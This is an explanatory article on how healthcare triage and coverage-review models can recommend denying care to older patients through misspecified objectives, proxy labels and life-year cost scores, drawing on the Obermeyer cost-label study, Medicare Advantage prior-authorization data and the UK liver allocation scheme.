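# How triage AI comes to recommend denying care to older patients, and how rules can block it

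## Triage models and the ways they come to recommend harm

A triage model is software that scores patients, or requests for their care, to help decide who gets care, how soon, or whether an insurer pays for it. Some of these models sort people who arrive at an emergency department. Others rank patients for a scarce treatment or a place on a special programme, and some US insurers use artificial intelligence to review requests for coverage. Health systems and payers apply one class of commercial risk-prediction tool to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates cited in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019).

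A triage model can recommend refusing an older patient a costly treatment that would have helped her. Sometimes the cause is a fault, such as a corrupted record or a programming mistake. But the model may also be working as its designers intended, towards a goal they chose badly, or the organisation that runs it may gain from refusals. The patient is refused treatment in each case, but the causes need very different repairs. Debugging the code, for example, will not stop refusals that result from a badly chosen goal.

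### What counts as triage

The word "triage" comes from the French *trier*, to sort. Iserson and Moskop (2007), in *Triage in Medicine, Part I*, set three conditions for triage in the strict sense. Care must be at least modestly scarce. A health worker must assess each patient's needs, usually in a brief examination. That worker must also follow an established plan rather than improvise or choose arbitrarily. Emergency department triage, in which a nurse sorts arrivals by urgency, meets all three conditions. On an ordinary day, every patient there can get treatment, though the less ill wait longer.

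Iserson and Moskop also recognise an extended sense, in which triage means any decision about allocating a scarce medical resource, and some patients may get none of it. Coverage review stretches the word further, because the reviewer need never meet the patient and the only scarce resource may be the payer's money. In all three activities, someone applies criteria fixed in advance to individual patients, and some patients wait longer than others or get nothing. A model can supply the criteria for each as a score.

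Emergency triage and the allocation of scarce treatment differ most in who is harmed by an error. In emergency triage, giving a patient too low a priority (under-triage) harms that patient through pain or complications, while too high a priority harms the other people in the queue. When treatment is scarce, a mistake takes a machine or a bed from one patient and gives it to another, so the harm has to be measured across all patients. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) used the records of 807 intubated COVID-19 patients at a New York City medical centre to derive a new rule for allocating ventilators. In simulated shortages, their rule cut excess deaths by up to 25% compared with both New York State's official guidelines and first come, first served. The simulation used only one centre's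 records, and the researchers say that nobody could ethically run a prospective trial of such rules.

In coverage review, the insurer saves money when it wrongly denies care and loses money when it wrongly approves it. A patient who is wrongly denied has to wait, pay or go without. A triage nurse does not gain or lose money this way. Moskop and Iserson (2007), in *Triage in Medicine, Part II*, point out that triage criteria ignore who owns the resources and whether the patient can pay, whereas coverage review decides whether the insurer will pay.

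Even in strict triage, someone has to decide what the triage is for. Dominique-Jean Larrey, Napoleon's chief surgeon, held that the dangerously wounded should come first, whatever their rank. When the first shipment of penicillin reached North Africa in 1943, US military physicians gave it to soldiers with gonorrhoea, whom they could return to duty, rather than to soldiers with infected wounds. The two plans served different objectives, and a wounded soldier in 1943 might reasonably have preferred a different one from the physicians'. A model's objective is the quantity that its makers build or instruct it to maximise or minimise.

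### Medicare, prior authorization and appeals

Medicare is the US federal insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. The government pays for care in traditional Medicare, while a private insurer provides the benefits in Medicare Advantage. Prior authorization is the approval a doctor or hospital must get from the payer before giving a service, if the payer is to cover it. Post-acute care is the nursing, rehabilitation or home care that follows a hospital stay. The dispute over nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long a patient will need such care, concerns this kind of coverage. An appeal is a request for a second decision on a denial, and the overturn rate is the share of appealed denials that are reversed.

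According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis of federal data by a US health-policy research group, 99% of Medicare Advantage enrollees need prior authorization for some services, most commonly expensive ones such as hospital stays, skilled nursing and chemotherapy. Insurers decided about 170 requests per 100 enrollees in 2024, compared with about 2 per 100 people in traditional Medicare, which requires approval for only a short list of services. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%) wholly or in part, for example by approving only 10 of 14 therapy sessions. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

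That last figure is not an error rate, because people choose which denials to appeal, and KFF notes that some reversals may only mean that the first request lacked the right documents. About 3.6 million denials were never appealed, and the appeals data cannot show how many of those were wrong. The denial rate appears higher for 2025. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, reports a later KFF count in which Medicare Advantage plans denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of appealed denials. But that count draws on disclosures from only 14 companies, so the figures for the two years do not establish a trend.

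### One patient's path through a model

Suppose a 70-year-old woman has diabetes, high blood pressure and weak kidneys, and her health system uses the tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The tool picks patients for a care-management programme, which provides dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments for people with complex needs. The tool allocates a scarce service and does not triage emergencies or review coverage. Because places are expensive, the health system wants to give them to the patients who would benefit most, and it assumes these are the patients with the greatest needs.

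The model starts with a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, which include age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developers left race out. Claims record only the care a patient received, so if she missed a specialist appointment because she had no way to get there, they don't show a visit or its cost.

From these inputs the model predicts the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Developers train such a model on past patients whose outcomes they already know, and the recorded outcome it learns to predict, in this case spending, is called the label. Spending is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, which is how much care she needs.

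Her predicted spending becomes a score, in this case a percentile rank among the patients. A threshold is the cut-off at which a score triggers a recommendation, and this health system used two. Above the 97th percentile, the software automatically identifies her for enrolment. Between the 55th and the 97th, it refers her to her primary-care doctor, who sees information from her records and considers whether the programme would help. Below the 55th, the doctor gets no prompt, and she stays out of the programme unless someone thinks of it.

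The final step is acting on the recommendation. This can happen automatically, be left to a doctor, or not happen. This step is the natural place for a rule-based block, a fixed condition that stops a recommendation from taking effect whatever the score.

### Where harm enters

Training a model to predict a poorly chosen label can make it underestimate some patients' needs. The model in the study predicted spending, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so its scores understated Black patients' needs. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The same error can affect anyone who needs care but has not been getting it. The doctors who made the final enrolment decisions corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3%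 in a simulation that drew patients at random within each score band at the real enrolment rates.

A correct prediction can also lead to a bad recommendation if someone weighs it badly. Take a case from emergency triage. A model gives a man with chest pain a 20% chance of a heart attack, and 20% is right. Whether he should go for urgent tests depends on how much worse it is to miss a heart attack than to refer a healthy man needlessly. If a miss counts *k* times as much as a needless referral, and *p* is the probability of a heart attack, then referral is the better choice when

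*k* × *p* > 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* > 1/(1 + *k*).

If *k* is 9, the threshold is 10% and he goes for tests, but if *k* is 1, the threshold is 50% and he goes home with the same prediction. His care therefore depends on whoever set *k*, and there is no purely technical way to choose it. *The AI inversion model* (Cohen, Nissanholtz-Gannot and Adler, 2026), a theoretical proposal for a safety filter on medical AI, describes its own cut-offs as placeholders that ethics committees would have to replace with values suited to each department's tolerance for risk.

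A triage model can also recommend harm because of a technical error, which is a fault in data, code or deployment that makes a system depart from its own specification. For example, a hospital laboratory might switch its reports of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, so that a normal result of 0.9 becomes about 80. Software that still expects the old unit would treat healthy kidneys as failed. If the hospital ranks patients for ventilators by organ failure, someone with good prospects could drop to the bottom of the list.

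Even when a model's data, label and threshold are sound, its user may gain from denying care. Medicare pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed sum per member (capitation), so the insurer saves money when it refuses a service. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, describes this as a potential incentive to deny care. The inspectors sampled 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray in *Medicare Advantage Regulatory Scrutiny Keeps Pace with Growth* (2022). Medical Economics reports in *Some Medicare Advantage programs denying medically necessary care* that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. One common cause was that insurers applied their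 own clinical criteria, such as requiring an x-ray before a more advanced scan.

None of this proves that money drove those denials, and the inspectors sampled denials in general, whether or not software was involved. The incentive still matters for models because it affects which errors an insurer notices. The insurer will see in its accounts that a model approves too much, but excess denials make the accounts look better, so someone has to look for them.

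### Wrong goals, technical errors and disagreement about age

The laboratory mix-up and the spending label can both keep a sick patient from care, but an engineer who compares each system with its specification will find only the mix-up. Correcting the units makes that software do what its designers meant, whereas the tool trained on the spending label already meets its specification. Obermeyer and colleagues checked predicted against actual costs and found the tool about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. SCAN Health Plan's presentation of the study, *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, has a slide describing these predictions with the words "Exactly as we designed it to do". Predicting spending is a misspecified objective, meaning one that differs from what the designers or the affected patients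 want, so that pursuing it well causes harm.

Predicting spending more accurately does not correct this bias. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated an average of $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. If two equally sick people differ by that amount, a perfect forecast of spending will always give the one with lower spending a lower priority, while a less accurate forecast would do so less consistently.

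The claims accurately record spending, which is what the specification called for. They would be faulty only as records of need, so the missing care is not missing data, and this is not a technical error.

A model can recommend denying care to an older patient even when it works correctly and pursues the goal the hospital chose. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients, aged 50 and 80. The data are clean, the model predicts survival accurately, and the hospital has openly decided to save as many lives as it can. The model recommends denying the ventilator to the 80-year-old, partly because of her age. Grand-Clément and colleagues call age a strong predictor of outcomes in COVID-19, and add that ethicists disagree about whether triage should use it. Some people consider age evidence about survival, like a blood test. Others think that nobody should be denied a ventilator for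 belonging to an age group, even if the statistics about the group are right. Moskop and Iserson describe principles of justice that conflict in this case. The principle of utility allows bad outcomes for some patients if the total benefit is greatest, while a principle of equal chances, applied strictly, would give the 50-year-old no advantage.

Calling the hospital's objective misspecified requires saying what the right objective is, and people who fully understand the system disagree about that. Cohen and colleagues try to separate wrongful bias from justified priority, which in their account may rest on severity or expected benefit, and they say their filter could compare an elderly and a younger surgical patient without ageism. But the dispute is about expected benefit itself. If the younger patient stands to gain more years from the operation, someone has to decide, before any formula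 can run, whether those years count.

Developers also can't avoid the decision by deleting age from the inputs. The care-management tool excluded race and still reproduced a racial gap. A model with no birth date would still have diagnoses, medications and type of insurance, and Medicare coverage alone is a good guide to a patient's age.

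## How weighing cost against life-years leads to denial for older patients

A triage model can recommend denying treatment to an older patient even when nobody else needs the bed, if its objective weighs the cost of her treatment against the life-years, or extra years of life, it would add. The calculation need not include her age.

### A score that subtracts cost

Suppose a treatment raises a patient's chance of surviving an illness from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and that she can expect *T* more years if she survives. She can then expect *p*₀ × *T* years without the treatment and *p*₁ × *T* years with it, so the treatment adds (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *T* life-years. Write *g* for the survival gain, *p*₁ − *p*₀. To compare this benefit with a bill, somebody has to choose a value *V*, in dollars, for one life-year. If the treatment costs *C*, then

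score = *V* × *g* × *T* − *C*.

Software that uses this score recommends treatment when the score is above zero and denial when it is below. Age affects the score only through *T*, because older people have fewer years left on average.

In an invented example, a treatment costs $40,000 and a health system values a life-year at $25,000. Two patients, aged 45 and 85, have the same illness, and the treatment raises each one's chance of survival by 20 percentage points, say from 60% to 80%. If they survive, the younger patient can expect 30 more years and the older one 5.

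Age 45: $25,000 × 0.20 × 30 − $40,000 = +$110,000

Age 85: $25,000 × 0.20 × 5 − $40,000 = −$15,000

The software recommends treating the 45-year-old and denying treatment to the 85-year-old. But a doctor would say the treatment works equally well for both, because at either age it saves the life of one in every five patients who get it.

The score reaches zero when *T* = *C* / (*V* × *g*), here $40,000 / $5,000, or 8 years, so the rule denies treatment to anyone expected to live less than eight more years. To qualify, the 45-year-old needs a survival gain of about 0.05, while the 85-year-old needs 0.32, about six times as much. If the treatment cost less than $25,000, both patients would get it, so the older patient is denied only more expensive care.

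The most defensible basis for a figure like $25,000 is what the health system pays to gain a life-year elsewhere. At that rate, $40,000 would buy 1.6 life-years for other patients, compared with 1.0 for the 85-year-old (0.20 × 5) and 6.0 for the 45-year-old. A supporter of the score can argue that refusing the 85-year-old reflects how much good the money does for others, not a judgment that she is unworthy, but only if the money is spent on other patients. If the health system spends it on them, refusing her adds 0.6 of a life-year overall. If an insurer with a fixed payment per member keeps it, the refusal loses one life-year and adds none.

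The denial also depends on what the designers decided to count. If they count lives instead of life-years, the two patients rank equally, because each has the same 0.20 gain. Both are treated if the designers price a life above $200,000, and both are denied treatment if the price is lower. Designers can also cap the horizon by ignoring any years beyond a fixed point.

| What the score counts (invented example) | Patient aged 45 | Patient aged 85 |
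|---|---|---|
| All remaining years | +$110,000 | −$15,000 |
| Years up to a 10-year horizon | +$10,000 | −$15,000 |
| Years up to a 5-year horizon | −$15,000 | −$15,000 |
| Lives, before subtracting cost | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The five-year cap makes the outcomes equal by denying treatment to both patients. The 45-year-old loses a treatment worth six expected life-years because the cap counts only five of them. The patients' medical prospects are the same in every row.

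### Why deleting age changes little

The formula does not include the patient's age, so developers cannot fix the problem by deleting age from it. They could remove the date of birth from the model that estimates *T*, but if the 85-year-old is frail and has heart failure, the model may still estimate five years from those facts alone, leaving her score at −$15,000. The effect would disappear only if the model estimated the same *T* for both patients, which would make it bad at predicting survival. Any improvement in its predictions would bring the gap back.

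Deleting the birth date would change the estimates for some patients. A fit 85-year-old with few diagnoses would no longer get a short estimate because of her age alone, and the estimate for a 45-year-old with several chronic illnesses might fall below eight years. Older patients as a group would still get most of the denials.

A hospital can deliberately try to save the most life-years without recording age. *Crisis Standards of Care Guidelines for the COVID-19 Pandemic* sets out a plan from Fresno for allocating scarce treatment. It proposes using a comorbidity index, a score for a patient's long-term illnesses, to help assign priority. The paper notes that others had suggested the index as a tiebreaker, to save the most life-years when two patients are equally likely to leave hospital alive. Long-term illnesses accumulate with age, so the tiebreaker would tend to favour younger patients.

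How useful age is to a model depends on the model's objective. When Grand-Clément and colleagues simulated ventilator shortages, their objective was to save lives, not life-years. With 180 ventilators, a rule based only on a score for organ failure excluded an average of 191.7 patients from ventilation. A rule that also used age excluded an average of 233.5, and more patients died. The researchers suggest that age may have predicted death poorly in this group, or that dividing patients into finer categories made the estimates less accurate. The simulation can't show which explanation is right, though the first is hard to reconcile with their own description of age as a strong predictor. Age would be much harder to leave out under a life-year objective, because the score would count the years each patient has left.

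Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that what a model predicts often matters more for fairness than which inputs it uses. They say that removing sensitive inputs is usually ineffective and often counterproductive. The spending label in the care-management tool is another example of this problem, although that tool used cost as a proxy for need, while here the designers openly subtract cost.

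### Is the denial an error or a policy?

If an engineer redoes the 85-year-old's sum by hand with checked inputs and still gets −$15,000, the denial is not a technical error.

The objective is misspecified if it differs from what the people responsible meant to do. Suppose the health system has told the public that it tries to save as many lives as it can afford, but a developer, perhaps copying a textbook formula, multiplied each life by the patient's remaining years. The denial is then a mistake, even though every number in it is right. If the health system had instead held a public consultation, announced that it would count life-years, and published the $25,000 figure, the same denial would be a matter of policy. Critics could still call it unjust, but they would have to argue against the policy itself, because the system would be working as intended.

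The five remaining years may be an average for people of 85, and this patient may be fit enough to expect nine. Her correct score would then be +$5,000, so the denial would be wrong by the policy's own standard, even though the code has no bug and the average is accurate. People who support counting life-years would have as much reason to object to this denial as people who oppose the practice.

### Arguments for counting years

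The argument for counting life-years is based on benefit. The Fresno plan compares a person with 10 years to live and a person with 20. If all else is equal, the life-years approach gives the scarce resource to the second person, because that person and the community both gain more. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a guide to allocating neurosurgical care, adds that a year gained counts the same at 80 as at 30. On this view, an older patient gets lower priority only because she has fewer years to gain.

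Many health economists also adjust for quality. A quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, is a life-year weighted by the patient's health during it, with full health counting as 1. The weight is meant to reflect that treatment should give people good years as well as more of them, but it also changes who qualifies. In the invented example, a patient in full health needs 8 remaining years to break even, while a patient whose years count at 0.5 because of a lasting disability would need 16.

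The fair innings argument also gives older patients lower priority, but on the basis of the years they have already had. It holds that everyone has a claim to a normal lifespan. The health economist Alan Williams, whom *One and done?* quotes, wrote that "it is not a tragedy to die in old age", although it is always a misfortune for someone who wants to go on living, whereas dying early is both a tragedy and a misfortune. He thought that elderly people, himself included, should accept lower priority and not expect as much spending on a health improvement as someone unlikely ever to reach their age.

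The life-year and fair innings arguments are easy to confuse because both usually favour the young. They give different results for a 45-year-old with a second illness that leaves her only five years to live. Her life-year score is −$15,000, the same as the 85-year-old's, but the fair innings view puts her first because she has had 40 fewer years. A health system that defends a life-year score by appealing to fair innings is therefore defending a different rule from the one in its software.

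In *The Lancet* in 2009, Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed the complete lives system, which favours people who have not yet lived a complete life but also considers prognosis and how many lives a choice would save. It ranks adolescents and young adults above both infants and older people, partly because others have already invested in their upbringing and they have not yet benefited from it. *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* describes a related "life projects" principle, which favours young to middle-aged people so that everybody gets the chance to raise children or make a career. Both rules differ from simply counting life-years saved, which would put infants first.

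### Equal worth and discrimination

Opponents answer that a health service owes equal concern to people, and that years are only something people have. The 85-year-old's five years are all she has left. Valuing every year equally does not treat the two patients equally if the one with fewer years always loses. The neurosurgical guide shows how hard it is to combine both ideas. It gives age a limited role in selecting patients, yet calls it unethical to refuse older patients, as a category, medically meaningful treatment.

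Equality can also support favoring younger patients. Hostiuc, Negoi and colleagues (2021), in *Age in the Time of COVID-19*, describe this preference as implying an equal right to reach an advanced age. An appeal to equality therefore can't settle the matter until somebody specifies whether people should be equal in the care they get now or in how long they live overall.

*Systemising triage*, a comparison of COVID-19 guidelines and the theories of justice behind them, credits Persad and colleagues with a well-known reply to the charge of discrimination. They argue that everyone who is old was once young, so a rule that favours the young gives each person the same priority at some point in life, which a rule about race or sex would never do. This is a good reply for a rule that has been in place for a lifetime, but it is weaker when a health system first adopts one. A woman who is 85 today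 may have been young before the treatment existed, so she would get lower priority now without ever having benefited from the rule.

This reasoning is harder to apply to disability, because many people are never disabled and others remain disabled for life. Narayanan and colleagues note that quality weights give disabled people lower priority. A designer can solve part of the problem by counting life-years without those weights. But when a disability shortens life, *T* is still smaller, so the patient still needs a more effective or cheaper treatment to qualify.

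*Human rights and COVID-19 triage* connects the objection to discrimination law, which a later section covers. It comments on a critical care protocol by Cook and colleagues and agrees with their rejection of cut-offs based on age or disability as unlawful direct discrimination. A life-year score has no such cut-off, as its designers could point out, but the commentary's definition of discrimination also includes policies that indirectly disadvantage older people without an objective and reasonable justification. A break-even at eight remaining years plainly disadvantages them, so the question is whether the extra life-years justify it, which was the original disagreement.

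The arguments for preferring the young clearly seem strongest when two people need a machine that only one can have. The invented score goes further, because it leads to denying the 85-year-old care even though the bed is empty. Defending that denial also requires the claim about opportunity cost, including evidence that the savings reach other patients.

### What NICE and pandemic guidance did with age

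*Ethics guidelines on COVID-19 triage* compares 2020 guidelines from six European countries on choosing between patients competing for intensive-care beds and ventilators. The Italian society of intensive-care doctors considered both life expectancy and the probability of survival when judging benefit. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatment, asked doctors to assess patients on the Clinical Frailty Scale before admission. The scale grades people by how fit or dependent they are.

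NICE then restricted the scale to patients over a certain age. According to *Frailty Triage*, an ethical analysis of the guidance, NICE may have turned to frailty partly to avoid rationing by age. The restriction seems to have eased the worry about disability discrimination, but it explicitly brought age back in. Among patients over 65, the guidance potentially excluded only those who were frail. McNally and Lahey, cited in the analysis, object that a policy can be ageist even if it disadvantages only some older people. *Frailty Triage* also suggests that such a policy might be doubly discriminatory, because it singles out people who are both old and disabled.

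Some evidence supported treating the age groups differently. In a Canadian group of intensive-care patients, 36% of frail patients under 65 died within a year, compared with 59% of frail patients aged 65 or over. But about four in ten of the older frail patients were alive a year later, and the figures don't justify a sharp cutoff at 65. A doctor who used frailty and age together to estimate a patient's chances would follow the evidence more closely than one who applied the frailty scale only to patients on one side of that cutoff.

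Few guidelines adopted the fair innings argument, according to *Systemising triage*. The Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society put younger patients first only when patients ranked similarly on clinical grounds. The Canadian Medical Association suggested something similar, as did Pakistan's National Bioethics Committee, which specified five age ranges to compare. The Belgian Advisory Committee on Bioethics and the Spanish health ministry rejected the idea, and the ministry called it a violation of equal human dignity. Under the Australian and New Zealand rule, age never counts against a patient whose clinical priority is clearly higher, whereas in the invented score remaining years can outweigh any other fact about the patient.

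### The UK liver score, where younger patients lose

Software that counts life-years does not always disadvantage older patients. The UK's scheme for allocating donor livers ranks patients by how much survival they would gain from a transplant, without considering cost, and critics say it disadvantages younger patients.

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ allocation in the UK, introduced the scheme in March 2018. Before then, donor livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose patients by estimated need. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the health service considered giving priority to the sickest patients (need), those who would live longest after a transplant (utility), or those who would gain the most extra life from it (benefit). It chose benefit. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the expected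 results as more life-years from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

The scheme covers livers from donors who died of brain injury, which make up about half of all donor livers. When one becomes available, software uses 21 facts about each waiting patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. From these it predicts how long the patient would live with this liver and how long without a transplant. The difference is the Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The developers counted survival only over the next five years, so the score leaves out most of the decades that younger adults could gain.

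Seven patient charities criticised the cap in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), because it underestimates the benefit to younger people. They also quoted a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, which combined the records of patients at the Scottish transplant unit with synthetic data to work out what the score would predict. The predictions show where the age gap comes from:

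| Median prediction within five years (1,826 days) | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Both groups would survive close to the five-year ceiling with a transplant, so nearly all the difference in their scores comes from how long they would survive without one. Younger patients would live longer on the waiting list, which lowers their score, and any years they would gain after the fifth are not counted. The two groups were equally ill on the standard UK scale of liver disease, with a median of 56 in each. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the scheme mostly measures need, although it was supposedly adopted because it models survival after the transplant.

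In the invented example, a five-year cap removed the younger patient's advantage and left the two patients tied, because both had the same survival gain. In the liver score, older patients also have a larger predicted gain within the window, so they rank ahead of younger ones.

A longer horizon would change the order, though perhaps less neatly than critics of the cap expect. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients who received a transplant with patients who did not. Transplant recipients survived longer by 4.93 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.43 years at 30 to 49, 6.30 years at 50 to 69, and 3.67 years from 70 upwards. The oldest group gained least, but patients aged 50 to 69 gained about as much as those aged 30 to 49. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so these gaps may not be due to transplants alone. The study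 also averaged survival over a limited period, which probably understates the benefit, most of all for the youngest.

A patient group objected to the five-year cap in 2015, well before the scheme began, because the model did not count the extra years a younger patient loses by dying. The developers had chosen five years because their data went no further. The model's objective is therefore misspecified if the aim is to gain life-years, and the error came more from convenience than from any decision about what younger patients deserve.

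The scheme did better on its other aim, reducing deaths on the waiting list. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that waiting-list mortality fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplant was no worse. Attia and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme moved livers from younger to older patients and so evened out mortality across the ages. Someone who thinks the sickest should come first could call that a correction. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the improvement came from measuring need better, or from the simultaneous move to a national list, rather than from predicting benefit.

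Later figures do not show whether the early gains lasted. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which runs to September 2025, reports that between 6% and 12% of patients in each yearly group died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. The range before the scheme was 10% to 11%. Some of the later years include the pandemic, which makes the two periods hard to compare.

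The same review records a technical error on 11 September 2019, when an untested software change altered the number of patients who appeared in the matching runs. Staff removed the change eight days later. The five-year horizon followed the specification and was still in place after the developers updated the model in 2022. That update addressed a different problem. The model had predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the list than similar patients without it, so those with liver cancer had rarely received offers.

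Individual patients had difficulty finding out about the score's horizon and even more difficulty contesting it. Narayanan and colleagues retell a 2023 *Financial Times* investigation about Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old who discovered by accident that the score existed. She learned that doctors could not override it and that she could not appeal. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 through other routes. The 133 transplants disprove Trivedi's claim, but younger patients may still have received fewer livers than equally ill older ones. NHS Blood and Transplant did not say how many younger patients were waiting or how ill they were.

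An official review has since proposed changes. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to a September 2025 draft, endorses recommendations to create an appeals process, use a score based on need that includes quality of life, and stop using age as an "unadjusted variable". Removing age might achieve more here than in the invented example, because the standard severity scores were the same in both age groups and so carry little information about age. Narayanan and colleagues still prefer better data, or an explicit constraint on the age distribution of recipients, because these would address what the model predicts.

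NHS Blood and Transplant has also had to reconsider how age affects priority for heart transplants. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children, whom earlier rules placed behind adults, will get higher priority for adult donor hearts. PSC Support complained that changes agreed by the liver scheme's own advisers had still not been made after more than five years.

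## When the model is trained to predict the wrong thing

The designers of a life-year score have to write down how they weigh one patient against another, so critics can read the formula and object to it. Many triage models have no such formula. Instead, a developer picks an outcome from past records and trains the model to predict it. But the records seldom contain what a hospital most wants to know, such as how much a patient needed a nurse's help. Hospitals and insurers record what her care cost, which diagnoses she received and whether she died.

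A model can accurately predict the label it was trained on and still direct care to the wrong people if that label differs from patients' need. Obermeyer and colleagues call this label choice bias, meaning the difference between the best possible prediction of what matters and the prediction of a model trained on the recorded label. Ordinary accuracy tests don't detect this bias because they compare the model's predictions with that same label.

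### Spending as a stand-in for illness

The founding study of this problem in health care was published in 2019 and examined the care-management tool, which allocates places on a scarce programme. Obermeyer and colleagues had access that outsiders rarely get to the tool's scores, inputs and label, along with the patients' medical records. They studied every primary-care patient whom a large academic hospital had enrolled from 2013 to 2015 in risk-based contracts, which make the hospital bear part of the cost of its patients' care. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, over about 100,000 patient-years. The patients were 51 years old on average, and 28.8% had Medicare.

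The tool looked fair when judged by cost, but not when judged by illness. Even among the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059, yet Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. A count of diagnoses is a crude measure, so the researchers also compared laboratory tests and blood pressure. At equal scores, Black patients had worse hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher and their HbA1c, a marker of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers estimate that gaps of that size imply differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

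The cause was the spending gap between equally sick Black and white patients. It shrank from $1,801 to $1,144 a year when the researchers matched patients on their specific illnesses and not just the number of them. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the difference. The researchers point to transport, work, childcare, distrust and doctors' prejudices. In one trial they cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor.

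To see how the gap affected who got places, the researchers simulated a programme without it. They compared a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, the share of Black patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

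The 46.5% figure comes from swaps that relied on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance. The swaps also went in one direction only, so a very sick White patient below the cut-off could never gain a place. For both reasons, the figure is not a forecast of what a better model would achieve.

A second experiment gives a more realistic figure. The researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models had the same inputs, without race, and differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model ranked at or above its 97th percentile.

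| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, a drawback for a health system that runs the programme to save money. The manufacturer could defend predicting total cost on this ground, since the programme is partly meant to cut costs. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that care-management programmes do not reduce spending overall. They mostly prevent crises that put people in hospital, while spending on primary care and home help rises. Even a health system concerned only with its budget would therefore have reason to predict avoidable cost instead of total cost.

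A health system could also keep the original score and add a second one that predicts health. If staff had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of the original score, 26.9% of those enrolled would have been Black, compared with 19.2% of the patients doctors actually enrolled.

### What has changed since 2019

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The researchers called this a first step and hoped the company would build a fuller measure of health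 into a later version.

A newer audit suggests that racial bias was only part of the error caused by the cost label. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the synthetic data that the 2019 team had published in place of the confidential records. They converted the cost-based score into a prediction of chronic illness and grouped patient-years with similar predictors of illness. The score understated illness in the sickest groups, which held about a third of the patient-years, and overstated it in the others. These errors cancelled out in the average, so the researchers detected no overall error across all patients.

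Black patients were over-represented in that underrated third. The score was too low for both races there, but a gap between Black and White patients remained. The two problems need different repairs, because a developer who only evened out the scores between races would leave very sick White patients underrated. The audit used synthetic data, which may copy the statistical patterns of real records imperfectly, so it is weaker evidence than the original study about the size of these errors.

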